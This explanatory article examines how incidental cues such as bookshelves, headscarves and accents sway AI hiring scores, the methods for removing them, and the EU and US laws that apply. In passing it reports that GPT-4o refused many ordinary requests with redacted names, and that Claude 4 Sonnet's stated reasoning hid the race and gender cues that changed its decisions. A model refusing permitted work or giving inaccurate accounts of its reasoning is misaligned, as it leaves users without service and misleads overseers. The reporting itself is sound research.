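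No published study appears to have changed only the room or the clothes in recordings of complete interview answers and had a multimodal language model score the results. Such a test could show whether a relevant answer reduces the influence of appearance, as the written profiles may have done for Alvero and colleagues' participants. It wouldn't have to be large. With 50 recordings, four versions of each and 20 scores per version, it would need 4,000 scores, far fewer than the roughly 4.7 million judgements Kolli and colleagues collected from each of their six models.

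## Attempts to remove the influence of incidental signals

A developer who finds that a bookshelf in the background raises candidates' scores can hide the room from the model, retrain the model, tell it to ignore the room, or edit its internal calculations. An employer that can't change the model may advise candidates about their rooms or ask recruiters to correct the scores.

### Hiding the room

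Blurring the background works poorly when candidates choose it themselves, because the blur is also a signal. In Cook and colleagues' experiment with photographs, according to The Psychologist, faces in front of blurred backgrounds got some of the lowest competence ratings, while bookcases, plants and blank walls got the highest. Ross, one of the researchers, says in INTHEBLACK's *what your zoom teams background say about you* that he had expected the opposite, because a blur hides the room. Blurred backgrounds still rated higher than an unblurred living room, so blurring may help a candidate who would otherwise show her living room and harm one with a plain wall. Scott and Roulin found no such effect in recorded interviews, where raters also heard the answers.

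If the platform blurs or replaces every background before scoring, a candidate's choice to blur no longer reveals anything. The developer also needs to train the model on recordings treated the same way, because a model trained only on sharp backgrounds may respond unpredictably to blurred ones.

Cropping to the face removes more of the room, though not its lighting, and may reduce performance only slightly. None of the three networks that Ras and colleagues tested performed significantly better with the entire frame than with the face alone.

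*Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) tested software that recognises what people in videos are doing. Isolating the person from the background made the software rely less on the scene, but accuracy fell on video collections where the action and the scene usually go together. In hiring, a similar drop in accuracy may be an improvement. With the invented raters who gave 6 points for a shelf, a model that couldn't detect shelves matched the ratings less closely but measured answer quality better. A developer who judges a crop only by agreement with raters could therefore reject one that helps the model measure answer quality.

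### Proxies and the Amazon case

Removing one signal doesn't help much if the model can get the same information from another. The standard example is a CV screener at Amazon. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters article, reported that a team had been building the tool since 2014 and that it gave applicants one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool wasn't rating applicants for software jobs in a gender-neutral way.

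Amazon's CV screener favoured CVs that resembled those in its training data. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and applicants from certain women's colleges, according to Goodman's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union. Amazon edited the tool to treat such terms as neutral. According to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, Amazon abandoned the tool by early 2017 because it couldn't be sure the tool wouldn't find other ways to discriminate. If most past hires were men, any sport, hobby or turn of phrase more common on men's CVs could raise a candidate's score, and nobody could list them all in advance.

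Proxies may not have been the only reason Amazon dropped its recruiting tool. Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) adds that the technology was returning results almost at random, which would have been reason enough to drop it even if it had treated men and women alike.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested how well Gemini 3 Flash could guess an applicant's gender and ethnicity from a CV without a name. They wrote 100 CVs for jobs in Singapore, then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of one sex and one of four ethnic groups. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.47 for gender when only languages were added, which was no better than with none of these details. Its score rose to 0.77 when activities were also included, 0.86 with volunteering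 and 0.98 with hobbies. For ethnicity, it scored about 0.97 with languages alone.

When 18 models compared each CV containing the added details with the same CV without them, the win rates of the best- and worst-treated groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. Chinese men usually had the highest win rate. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical details, so real CVs would probably produce smaller differences.

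A test that varies only the name can make name redaction look more effective than it is. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 60 Japanese-style CVs under men's and women's names. The CVs scored about 0.16 points higher out of ten with women's names. Redacting the names removed nearly all of the difference, which was bound to happen because the two versions of each CV were then identical. Unexpectedly, GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name.

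A video contains far more incidental details than a CV. If a shelf in the background raises a candidate's score because it is correlated with wealth, a model may still get some of the same information from the sharpness of the camera, the lighting or the candidate's shirt, even if the shelf is hidden.

### Dropping the face or the voice

Developers can also withhold a whole channel, such as voice, as HireVue did when it moved to transcripts. The most useful experiment on the effects is fairly old. *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning* (Booth, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) collected mock interviews from 733 people, mostly students, and had trained raters judge how hireable each one was. The researchers selected 262 men and 262 women with nearly equal average ratings, so that any difference between the sexes would come from the models. They trained separate models on words, on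 voice, on the face and upper-body movement, and on everything together.

| Model's input | Correlation with raters | Correlation for women minus that for men | Selection ratio | Correlation with raters after removing clues to gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Voice | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Face and movement | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| All three | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.38 |

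The selection ratio is the lower of the two sexes' selection rates divided by the higher, assuming an employer picks the top 10%. A ratio of 1 means equal rates.

Adding voice and face data to a model that used words raised the correlation by only 0.01 and made the model's accuracy differ more between men and women. Similarly, Hickman, Tay and Woo later found that neither voice nor face data improved predictions of cognitive ability when a model already used words.

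The selection ratios are weaker evidence than they look. Picking 52 of these 524 people at random would give an average ratio of about 0.82, because a random pick rarely contains exactly 26 men and 26 women. So 0.87 is effectively equal, and 0.76 isn't clearly worse. The 0.52 for face and movement would rarely happen by chance.

Booth and colleagues also tried to remove the clues to gender from each channel. They trained a second model to predict the speaker's gender, deleted the ten features it relied on most, and repeated this until its predictions were no better than chance. About two-thirds of the roughly 5,650 word features remained, but only 8 of the 125 voice features and essentially none of the 250 visual ones. With all three channels, the difference in accuracy between women and men fell from 0.09 to zero, while the correlation between the model's scores and the raters' scores fell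 from 0.46 to 0.38.

That trade seems reasonable, but it depends on knowing each person's sex. To remove clues about whether a candidate had a bookshelf in the same way, someone would first have to record which candidates had one.

Booth and colleagues tried a gentler method, rescaling every feature separately for men and women so that both sexes had the same average. This made sex easier to guess from the words. The guessing model's score rose from 0.73 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. This probably happened because most people never use most words. After separate rescaling, the value for an unused word is the same for all men but slightly different for all women, so it reveals each person's sex.

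### Changing the labels and the training

One way to try to reduce the influence of raters' preferences is to standardise how they rate candidates. Roulin and colleagues compared standardised with unstandardised ratings of real applicants to education programmes. Standardising reduced the differences related to sex, but not those related to other characteristics of the interviewees. Clear instructions for raters are still worth having, but a developer can't assume that they have removed raters' preferences from the labels.

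Balancing the training data has limits too. Booth and colleagues used equal numbers of men and women with nearly equal average ratings, and the face model was still much less accurate for men. Balancing also doesn't correct prejudiced ratings. *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (2023) describes an earlier interview model that often rated men substantially higher than women on social and communication skills. Its developers suspected that the raters had stereotyped the speakers. If so, adding more women rated the same way would have made the model reproduce the stereotype more precisely.

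Developers can balance the backgrounds in training data more easily than the people, because they can edit the backgrounds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a method for doing this with image classifiers. One model outlines the main object in each image, another fills the hole left by removing it, and the software pastes objects onto randomly chosen backgrounds for training. Applied to video interviews, the method would show the same speaker in front of a bookshelf in one copy and a blank wall in another, both with her original label.

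Swapping backgrounds could work even with biased labels, as the example of the invented raters shows. Their 6 points for a shelf stay in the labels, but the shelf in the picture no longer predicts which labels contain them. The model can then do no better than add 3 points to everyone's score, whatever is behind them. Swapping fails if people with shelves also tend to wear ironed shirts, because the shirts then predict the 6 points. It can also reduce accuracy. When *Seeing Beyond the Scene* trained models on people pasted into unrelated places, the models relied less on the background but did worse on ordinary videos.

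A developer can instead penalise group differences directly during training:

quantity to minimise = prediction error + λ × (difference between the groups' average scores)²

With λ at zero, the model is trained only to match the labels. As λ grows, training brings the groups' averages closer together but makes the model match the labels less closely. In the adversarial version, a second network is trained to predict the group from the first network's internal numbers, and training penalises the first network when the prediction is correct. *FairSSL* (2025) lists a 2020 example of this for personality assessment.

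The penalty covers only the groups and outcomes written into its formula. If men and women are equally likely to have a bookshelf, a model can satisfy a penalty on sex differences and still add 6 points for one. *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning based automated hiring* (Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 20 definitions of fairness in the literature and no agreement on when to use each. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV but recommended paying her less, so a penalty that equalised only hiring would not correct the pay gap.

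### Telling a model to ignore something

An employer using a prompted language model can instruct it not to consider a candidate's race, sex or surroundings. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions on race and gender. Their experiments used written CVs, so they don't cover surroundings, but they are a useful guide to how far an employer can trust an instruction.

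Karvonen and Marks found that instructions to avoid bias worked in a simple test, where models were given a CV and asked for a yes or no. The four open models they tested had race gaps of less than 2 percentage points in their interview recommendation rates. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 with some individual instructions. All the gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, even after the researchers deleted the phrases about diversity from Meta's description.

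Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap in one set-up, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer that tests this instruction with one version of the prompt therefore doesn't know whether it will still work after someone adds to the prompt.

Later studies also cast doubt on whether instructions work. Hoffstedde and colleagues told their five models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely. The advantage for women's names fell from 0.162 points to 0.137, a change that chance could easily explain. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might work better. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes hiring experiments in which differences of a few percentage points persisted when researchers changed the evaluation prompts.

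The gaps may be shrinking. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on about 24,000 pairs of applications each, without any anti-bias instruction. The one model from 2023 favoured white-sounding names by 2.1 points. Models from 2024 onwards either had no significant racial gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by 3.0 points at most. GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap on race or gender. These gaps are well below Karvonen and Marks's 12 points, but newer models may not be the whole explanation, because the 2026 study's prompts gave a company's name and location without describing its culture.

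*When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) studied image models that users can steer with text. Steering a model away from a person redirected its attention, but the person's demographic details could still be read from the model's overall summary of the picture. Telling a hiring model to look at the candidate rather than the room may likewise leave information about the room in the numbers it uses.

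### Editing what the model represents

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the model's internal numbers. As a language model processes a CV, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over texts about white people and over texts about Black people, and took the difference as a "race direction". They did the same for gender. Then, at every layer, they reset each candidate's position along the direction to the midpoint between the two groups:

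v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original list of numbers, u is the direction (scaled to length 1), v·u is the candidate's position along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If one group averages 3 along the direction and the other averages 1, the midpoint is 2. A candidate at 2.8 and a candidate at 1.1 both move to 2, and their positions in all perpendicular directions stay the same.

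In the four open models, the edit usually reduced the gaps to below 1 percentage point and always to below 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black university, even though the researchers had found the direction using other texts. Redacting names does not remove such clues. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 points, for Mistral Small, and 3.7 points, for the smaller Gemma-3 model.

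Similar methods exist for models that take images as input. *DSO* (2025) reduced the link between occupation and gender in such models. Developers can adjust the strength of the method, giving up some of the reduction for better general performance.

Fair results do not prove that the incidental information has been removed from a model. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) amplified the racial signal inside a language model and turned approvals into denials for all 32 sampled applicants with white-sounding names. Ordinary use doesn't amplify the signal like that, so the experiment shows only what the model could do. But it is a reason to repeat fairness tests after every update.

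To remove the influence of a bookshelf, a developer could average the model's internal activations over many video frames with a bookshelf and many without, then reset the activations along the direction of the difference. This might work, but the developer would need another direction for glasses, another for lighting, and one for every other signal they thought of. If the model links shelves with professors and professors with diligence, resetting the shelf direction at an early layer might stop it from inferring diligence, while at a later layer it may already have done so. The edit could also interfere with how the model judges a librarian's answer about books. And it requires access to the model's internals, which employers don't have when they rent a model from OpenAI or Google.

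### Leaving it to candidates

Many employers and careers advisers tell candidates to tidy the room and dress smartly. This is sensible for an individual candidate facing human raters. In *Effects of Background Cues on Videoconference Interview Ratings*, an experiment with 389 people, the cleanliness of the room affected ratings of both conscientiousness and interview performance, whether the candidate was at home or in an office. Candidates assessed by software are harder to advise because they don't know what raises their scores, and the same pair of glasses may affect scores differently in two systems.

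As more candidates follow advice to show a bookshelf, it becomes a weaker predictor. Among the employer's 1,000 candidates, 52% of those with a shelf were good hires, against 44% of the others. If half of those without a shelf added one, regardless of wealth, the figure for candidates with a shelf would fall to 49%, while the figure for the others would stay at 44%. If all of them added one, a shelf would predict nothing. A signal keeps its value only if it is harder to produce for people who lack the quality it is supposed to indicate, and a careless person can add a virtual bookshelf about as quickly as a careful one.

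The result is different if only some people can adapt. Suppose the 120 well-off candidates without a shelf learn about it from a paid interview coach and put one up, while none of the poorer ones do. Now 54% of candidates with a shelf are good hires, against 40% of those without. The gap has grown from 8 points to 14 because the shelf has become a better sign of wealth, so an employer checking whether it still predicts good hires would find that it predicts them better than before.

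The candidates who can't adapt are often the ones incidental signals already hurt, such as someone who shares a bedroom and has a laptop too slow for a virtual background. Relying on candidates to adapt also leaves the model unchanged, so it will keep favoring the same signals.

### Asking a person to check the score

Having a recruiter make the decision, which vendors often cite in answer to complaints about a score, helps only if the recruiter notices when the score is wrong. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened CVs with the help of simulated AI systems that preferred candidates of certain races. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time. Experienced recruiters filling real vacancies might be more careful, but the result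 gives little reason to rely on human review.

Occasionally overruling the software isn't enough to remove the influence of a candidate's background. Suppose a system recommends 60% of candidates with a shelf in the background and 40% of those without, and a recruiter reverses one decision in ten at random. The rates become 58% and 42%, so the gap shrinks only from 20 points to 16. To close it, she would have to know which decisions the shelf had affected and reverse those.

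The software's written reasons probably won't show whether an incidental signal affected its decision. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's apparent race or gender. Its reasoning never mentioned either. Asking for reasons also didn't reliably make decisions fairer. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, some models improved and others got worse, and the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 points in direct comparisons.

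Many recruiters see only the candidates whom the software ranks near the top, so they can reject someone it overrated but can't reconsider someone it ranked too low for them to see. An employer that wants human review to work could have recruiters rate candidates' answers before seeing the software's scores, and include a random sample of candidates whom the software would have rejected. Comparing the two sets of ratings would show where the software and the recruiters disagree, but the extra reviewing would reduce the time that the software saves.

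## What the law asks of a hiring signal

A private employer in the United States can usually reject a candidate for an arbitrary reason, such as having no bookshelf in the video background, unless the law forbids it. European law is stricter, but it has no rule written for incidental signals either. Rules about emotion recognition, discrimination and what candidates must be told determine whether a bookshelf, a headscarf or a tone of voice may affect a score.

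### Does the signal reveal an emotion?

The EU's AI Act bans the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. It covers job candidates as well as employees, since Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that it applies from recruitment to dismissal, both online and on site. The ban binds both employers and vendors.

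The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* interpret "emotion" widely. The term includes intentions, and a vendor can't avoid the ban by calling anger an "angry attitude". But the guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which means data about a person's body or behaviour. Freshfields, a law firm, gives facial expressions, posture and typing patterns as examples, and the guidelines also mention the voice. A system may detect a smile as long as it doesn't use the smile to infer an emotion.

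Applied to interview software, the guidelines seem to give these results:

| What the software does | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Hears a shaky voice and reports nervousness | Yes |
| Sees a frown and reports boredom | Yes |
| Measures the width of a smile and infers no emotion from it | No |
| Infers enthusiasm from the written text of an answer | No |
| Sees a bookshelf and reports conscientiousness | Probably not |
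| Hears a shaky voice and reports neuroticism | Unclear |

Inferring conscientiousness from a bookshelf falls outside the ban because the bookshelf isn't part of the candidate's body or behaviour, and conscientiousness is a lasting trait rather than an emotion. Neuroticism is harder to classify because psychologists define it partly by anxiety and moodiness. A vendor could say its software reports a lasting trait, but a regulator that doesn't accept "attitude" as a new name for an emotion might not accept "neuroticism" either.

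A headscarf is clothing, so it probably isn't biometric data by itself. The Act separately bans certain systems that use biometric data to deduce a person's religion, race or sexual orientation. Software that labelled a candidate as Muslim from her video might break that rule. Retorio's software rated an actress as much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf, but its output included nothing about her religion.

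The text of the emotion ban doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission's guidelines limit the ban to emotions inferred from such data. The Commission took this limit from the Act's definition of emotion recognition systems, to keep the rules consistent. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could still apply the ban to an emotion inferred from a room or a transcript. That wouldn't help a candidate whose room affected her conscientiousness score, because conscientiousness is a personality trait, not an emotion.

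The ban therefore depends heavily on whether a system infers emotion before it scores a candidate. One product might classify a smile as happiness and use that to predict hireability, while another predicts hireability directly from the smile. The two could give every candidate the same score, yet only the first clearly breaks the law. The EU banned emotion inference partly because it doubted that faces and voices reveal emotions reliably, and the evidence that they reveal conscientiousness is no better.

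### The EU's duties for high-risk hiring systems

Systems that the ban doesn't cover are still subject to legal duties, because the AI Act classifies most software that evaluates candidates as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that scores applicants' written or spoken answers and ranks the applicants for an interview. The spoken answers may come from video and audio. The software is still high-risk if a recruiter reviews the scores.

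Dividing a product into parts doesn't necessarily exempt it. Software that only transcribes speech might qualify for an exemption as preparatory work, but the Commission assesses connected components as one system if together they influence the decision. Systems that profile candidates can't use the exemptions, so most personality scoring shouldn't qualify.

BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?* lists risk management, documentation, human oversight and monitoring among the duties. Vendors must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and make their systems suitably accurate and robust. A conscientiousness score that changes when there is a bookshelf behind the candidate doesn't look robust, so it could fail the robustness requirement. However, the vendor defines its product's purpose, so Retorio could repeat its defence that the score measures the impression a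 candidate makes. The Act doesn't expressly require a study of criterion validity.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring systems. Products already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. So a vendor could launch a product in November 2027 and avoid the duties as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Video hiring products often change their underlying models, so their exemption will depend largely on whether replacing one language model with another counts as a significant change.

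### Does it disadvantage a protected group?

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American law on job discrimination, forbids employers from treating candidates differently because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers call this disparate treatment. The law also restricts disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without anyone intending it.

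A disparate-impact case has up to three stages. The candidate must first show that a particular practice causes a difference between groups. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the candidate can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative that affects the group less.

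The employer has to defend the signal's relevance only at the second stage. If a bookshelf in the background helps candidates equally, whatever their sex, ethnicity or religion, the case ends at the first stage, so using the signal could be lawful even if it doesn't predict job performance.

Even a signal that differs between groups may not produce a large enough gap. In the earlier example of raters who gave 6 points for a shelf, about 34% of candidates with a shelf passed, compared with 16% of those without. Suppose men and women give equally good answers but differ in how often they have a shelf:

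| Men with a shelf | Women with a shelf | Men who pass | Women who pass | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 1.00 |
| 60% | 40% | 27% | 23% | 0.86 |
| 70% | 30% | 29% | 21% | 0.74 |

American agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of disparate impact. By that rule of thumb, only the last row would raise concern, although a shelf doubles a candidate's chance of passing in all three rows. Courts also consider whether a gap is statistically significant, so the second row could also raise concern for an employer with many thousands of applicants.

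A headscarf is easier to connect to a protected group. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against the clothing chain Abercrombie & Fitch, which had rejected a Muslim applicant because her headscarf conflicted with its dress policy. The Court held that an employer may not make a religious practice a factor in hiring, even if it only suspects that the practice is religious. The ruling depended on the employer's motive, which an employer lacks if it doesn't know its software responds to headscarves. A rejected candidate might then have to rely on disparate impact and find enough other applicants with headscarves to prove it.

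Judging tone of voice raises claims of sex, national origin and disability discrimination, because pitch differs by sex, accent can reveal national origin, and a disability can affect speech. The Americans with Disabilities Act helps an individual more than Title VII does here, because it covers tests that screen out one disabled person as well as those that screen out a group. It also requires employers to choose and run tests so that the results reflect an applicant's skills rather than impaired speech, hearing or movement, unless the test is meant to measure speech, hearing or movement. Assessment psychologists similarly hold that a score should measure what it is said to measure.

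The federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases. The Employer Handbook's *When the EEOC Walks Away, Employees Can’t Sue the EEOC Instead* reports that President Trump told agencies in April 2025 to give these cases low priority. In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal laws on job discrimination, told staff to close disparate-impact charges by the end of the month, though investigators could still pursue disparate treatment.

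The change didn't repeal Title VII, so candidates can still sue employers themselves. But a rejected candidate rarely has the other applicants' scores, which the EEOC could have demanded during an investigation. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023 over its screening of job applications. His case, which doesn't concern voices or faces, was still in court in June 2026, according to WFTV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026).

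### State and city rules

Several states and New York City have added their own rules, most of which also depend on a difference between groups.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, bars employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and requires them to tell people when they use it for hiring decisions. It also forbids using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. It does not mention bookshelves, though they can reveal wealth as postcodes can.

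New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have an automated hiring tool independently audited no more than a year before they use it. They must publish how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, or gives them high scores. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio between the groups' rates, and the audit needn't cover religion or disability. A published audit could look good even if the tool marked down every candidate with a headscarf or a deaf accent.

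California's regulations on automated hiring took effect in October 2025. They apply the state's existing discrimination law to software, and mention systems that analyse facial expressions, word choice or voice in online interviews. An employer's efforts to test for bias can count in its favour. The regulations cover both religion and disability, so they give more protection to a candidate who wears a headscarf or has a speech impairment than New York City's audit does.

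On 6 October 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, a company that sells hiring tests. The ACLU (2026) says that Criteria's Emotify test, in which applicants match facial expressions to emotions, resembles clinical tests for autism and may screen out autistic people. The dispute over whether the test is job-related is much the same as for software that judges candidates' faces, though here the candidates judge the faces.

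Colorado had planned the broadest state law. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination by high-risk systems and to assess their effects every year. Industry critics had been sceptical of the act for years (Byte Back, 2026), and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, less than two months before the original was due to start. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops both duties but keeps requirements on disclosure and records. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these requirements, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

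The new Colorado law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. Seyfarth's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Replacement Law* (2026) reports that employers will have to give notice before using covered software and make further disclosures after a decision, though the state still has to write detailed rules. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* adds that the law provides for human review. These provisions may help a candidate who lost marks over her bookshelf more than the duty of care would have, because she doesn't need to belong to a protected group to receive a notice.

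### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

The most relevant discrimination case about speech involves D.K., a deaf Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) says she worked for the software company Intuit during five tax seasons, earned a bonus every year and led a team supporting about 400 tax associates. In 2024 her manager encouraged her to apply for a promotion. Intuit asked her to record a HireVue interview, then rejected her.

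The complaint makes two arguments about the interview, one of which is about access. D.K. asked Intuit for human captioning to follow the spoken questions. Intuit told her that HireVue had subtitles, but she found no option to turn them on when she started the interview. She had to rely on her browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes.

The complaint also challenges the scoring. It alleges that HireVue's speech recognition probably transcribed D.K.'s answers badly and that another model then scored the faulty text. It cites research in which several speech-recognition systems got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, roughly ten times the usual error rate. HireVue reports an error rate of under 10%, but that is an average over all speakers and can hide a much higher rate for a small group.

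D.K. had already had this problem at work, where Intuit used software to check how closely she followed scripts on customer calls. The software misheard her and reported deviations. Intuit moved her to text chat instead of correcting the measure. After her rejection, she received feedback advising her to give more concise answers and "practice active listening".

Intuit denies the allegations. HireVue says this hiring process didn't use an AI-backed assessment, according to Fisher Phillips' *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny*. If HireVue is right, the argument about scoring fails, because no model would have scored D.K.'s transcript. The argument about captions would still apply, because she needed to understand the questions whether a person or a model judged her answers.

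The feedback's return address and generic wording led D.K. to believe that it came from HireVue's software. That is weak evidence, but she had little else. According to the complaint, she requested her personnel file and received only minimal documents.

The ACLU filed the complaint in March 2025 with the EEOC and Colorado's Civil Rights Division. No outcome appears to be public. The EEOC's later policy change directly affects the claim that the software has a disparate impact by race, but it doesn't remove the duty to accommodate a disability, and the Colorado agency enforces state law.

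### Was the candidate told, and can they contest it?

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, which took effect in 2020, deals specifically with recorded interviews. Before using AI to analyse a video, an employer must tell the applicant, explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it evaluates, and get consent. If the applicant asks for the recording to be deleted, the employer must do so within 30 days of the request. Employers that rely solely on AI to choose who gets an in-person interview must also report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state.

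An accurate explanation of "general types of characteristics" can still be of little use to a candidate. A notice that the software evaluates visual features and tone of voice would cover a shelf in the background and a headscarf, but wouldn't tell her that either changes her score. The employer may not know this either if the vendor never ran a counterfactual test. The law also doesn't require employers to offer a different kind of interview to candidates who refuse consent.

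The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Its preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example. Automatically rejecting everyone below a pass mark would normally count as such a decision. An employer can still do this in some circumstances, such as with the applicant's explicit consent, but must usually let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening the wording of these rules, in a package separate from the AI Act amendments.

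Involving a recruiter doesn't necessarily avoid the restriction on automated decisions. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor's ranking of candidates if a recruiter almost always follows it.

In 2025 the court also considered how much a company must explain, in the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court said she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how her data had been used, and suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. For a video interview, the employer would apply a counterfactual test and tell the candidate whether they would have passed with another background or tone of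 voice.

The GDPR also requires personal data to be relevant to the purpose and limited to what is necessary, which is the closest any of these laws comes to a general ban on irrelevant signals. A candidate could reasonably argue that her living room isn't needed to assess her for a warehouse job. The employer would normally need stronger justification for processing data about the headscarf, because they reveal religion. But the GDPR's rules are easier to apply to the recording than to conclusions drawn from it, so Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a separate right to reasonable inferences. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system the AI Act doesn't ban may still break the GDPR.

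### The lie-detector suit against CVS

Massachusetts bans lie-detector tests in hiring and requires employers to say so in a notice to applicants. Brendan Baker sued under this older law after applying to the pharmacy chain CVS for a supply-chain job in January 2021. He recorded a HireVue interview and wasn't hired. According to HR Dive, he later learned that HireVue had used technology from the company Affectiva to analyse his face. The *Second Amended Complaint* calls the interview a lie-detector test and says he wouldn't have taken part if he had known.

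The timing makes the allegation of facial analysis plausible, because some older HireVue assessments may still have scored faces in early 2021.

The state's definition of a lie detector covers devices used to give an opinion on a person's honesty. A tone-of-voice score labelled "integrity" might therefore qualify, as might an honesty score that rises when a bookshelf is visible. An extraversion score probably wouldn't, even if it came from the same recording.

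CVS asked the court to dismiss the claim about the missing notice. It argued that individuals had no right to sue over the notice and that Baker hadn't suffered the kind of injury the law requires, according to Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024). Judge Patti Saris rejected both arguments in February 2024 and let the claim proceed, as New England Biz Law Update (2024) reported. Her ruling didn't settle whether a HireVue interview is a lie detector, because an employer owes applicants the notice whether or not it uses one.

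Baker settled his individual claims in July 2024, according to Mealey's *Man, CVS Settle Claims Employment Interview Included Undisclosed AI Lie Detector* (2024). Within two months, his lawyers had filed proposed class actions against two more retailers over missing notices. Barclay Damon's *Massachusetts Employers Required to Provide Job Applicants Notice* explains that the statute provides for damages of at least $500 per violation. An employer that left the notice off 10,000 applications could therefore face a claim for $5 million. It could avoid such claims by adding the notice to its application form, without changing how its software scores faces or voices.
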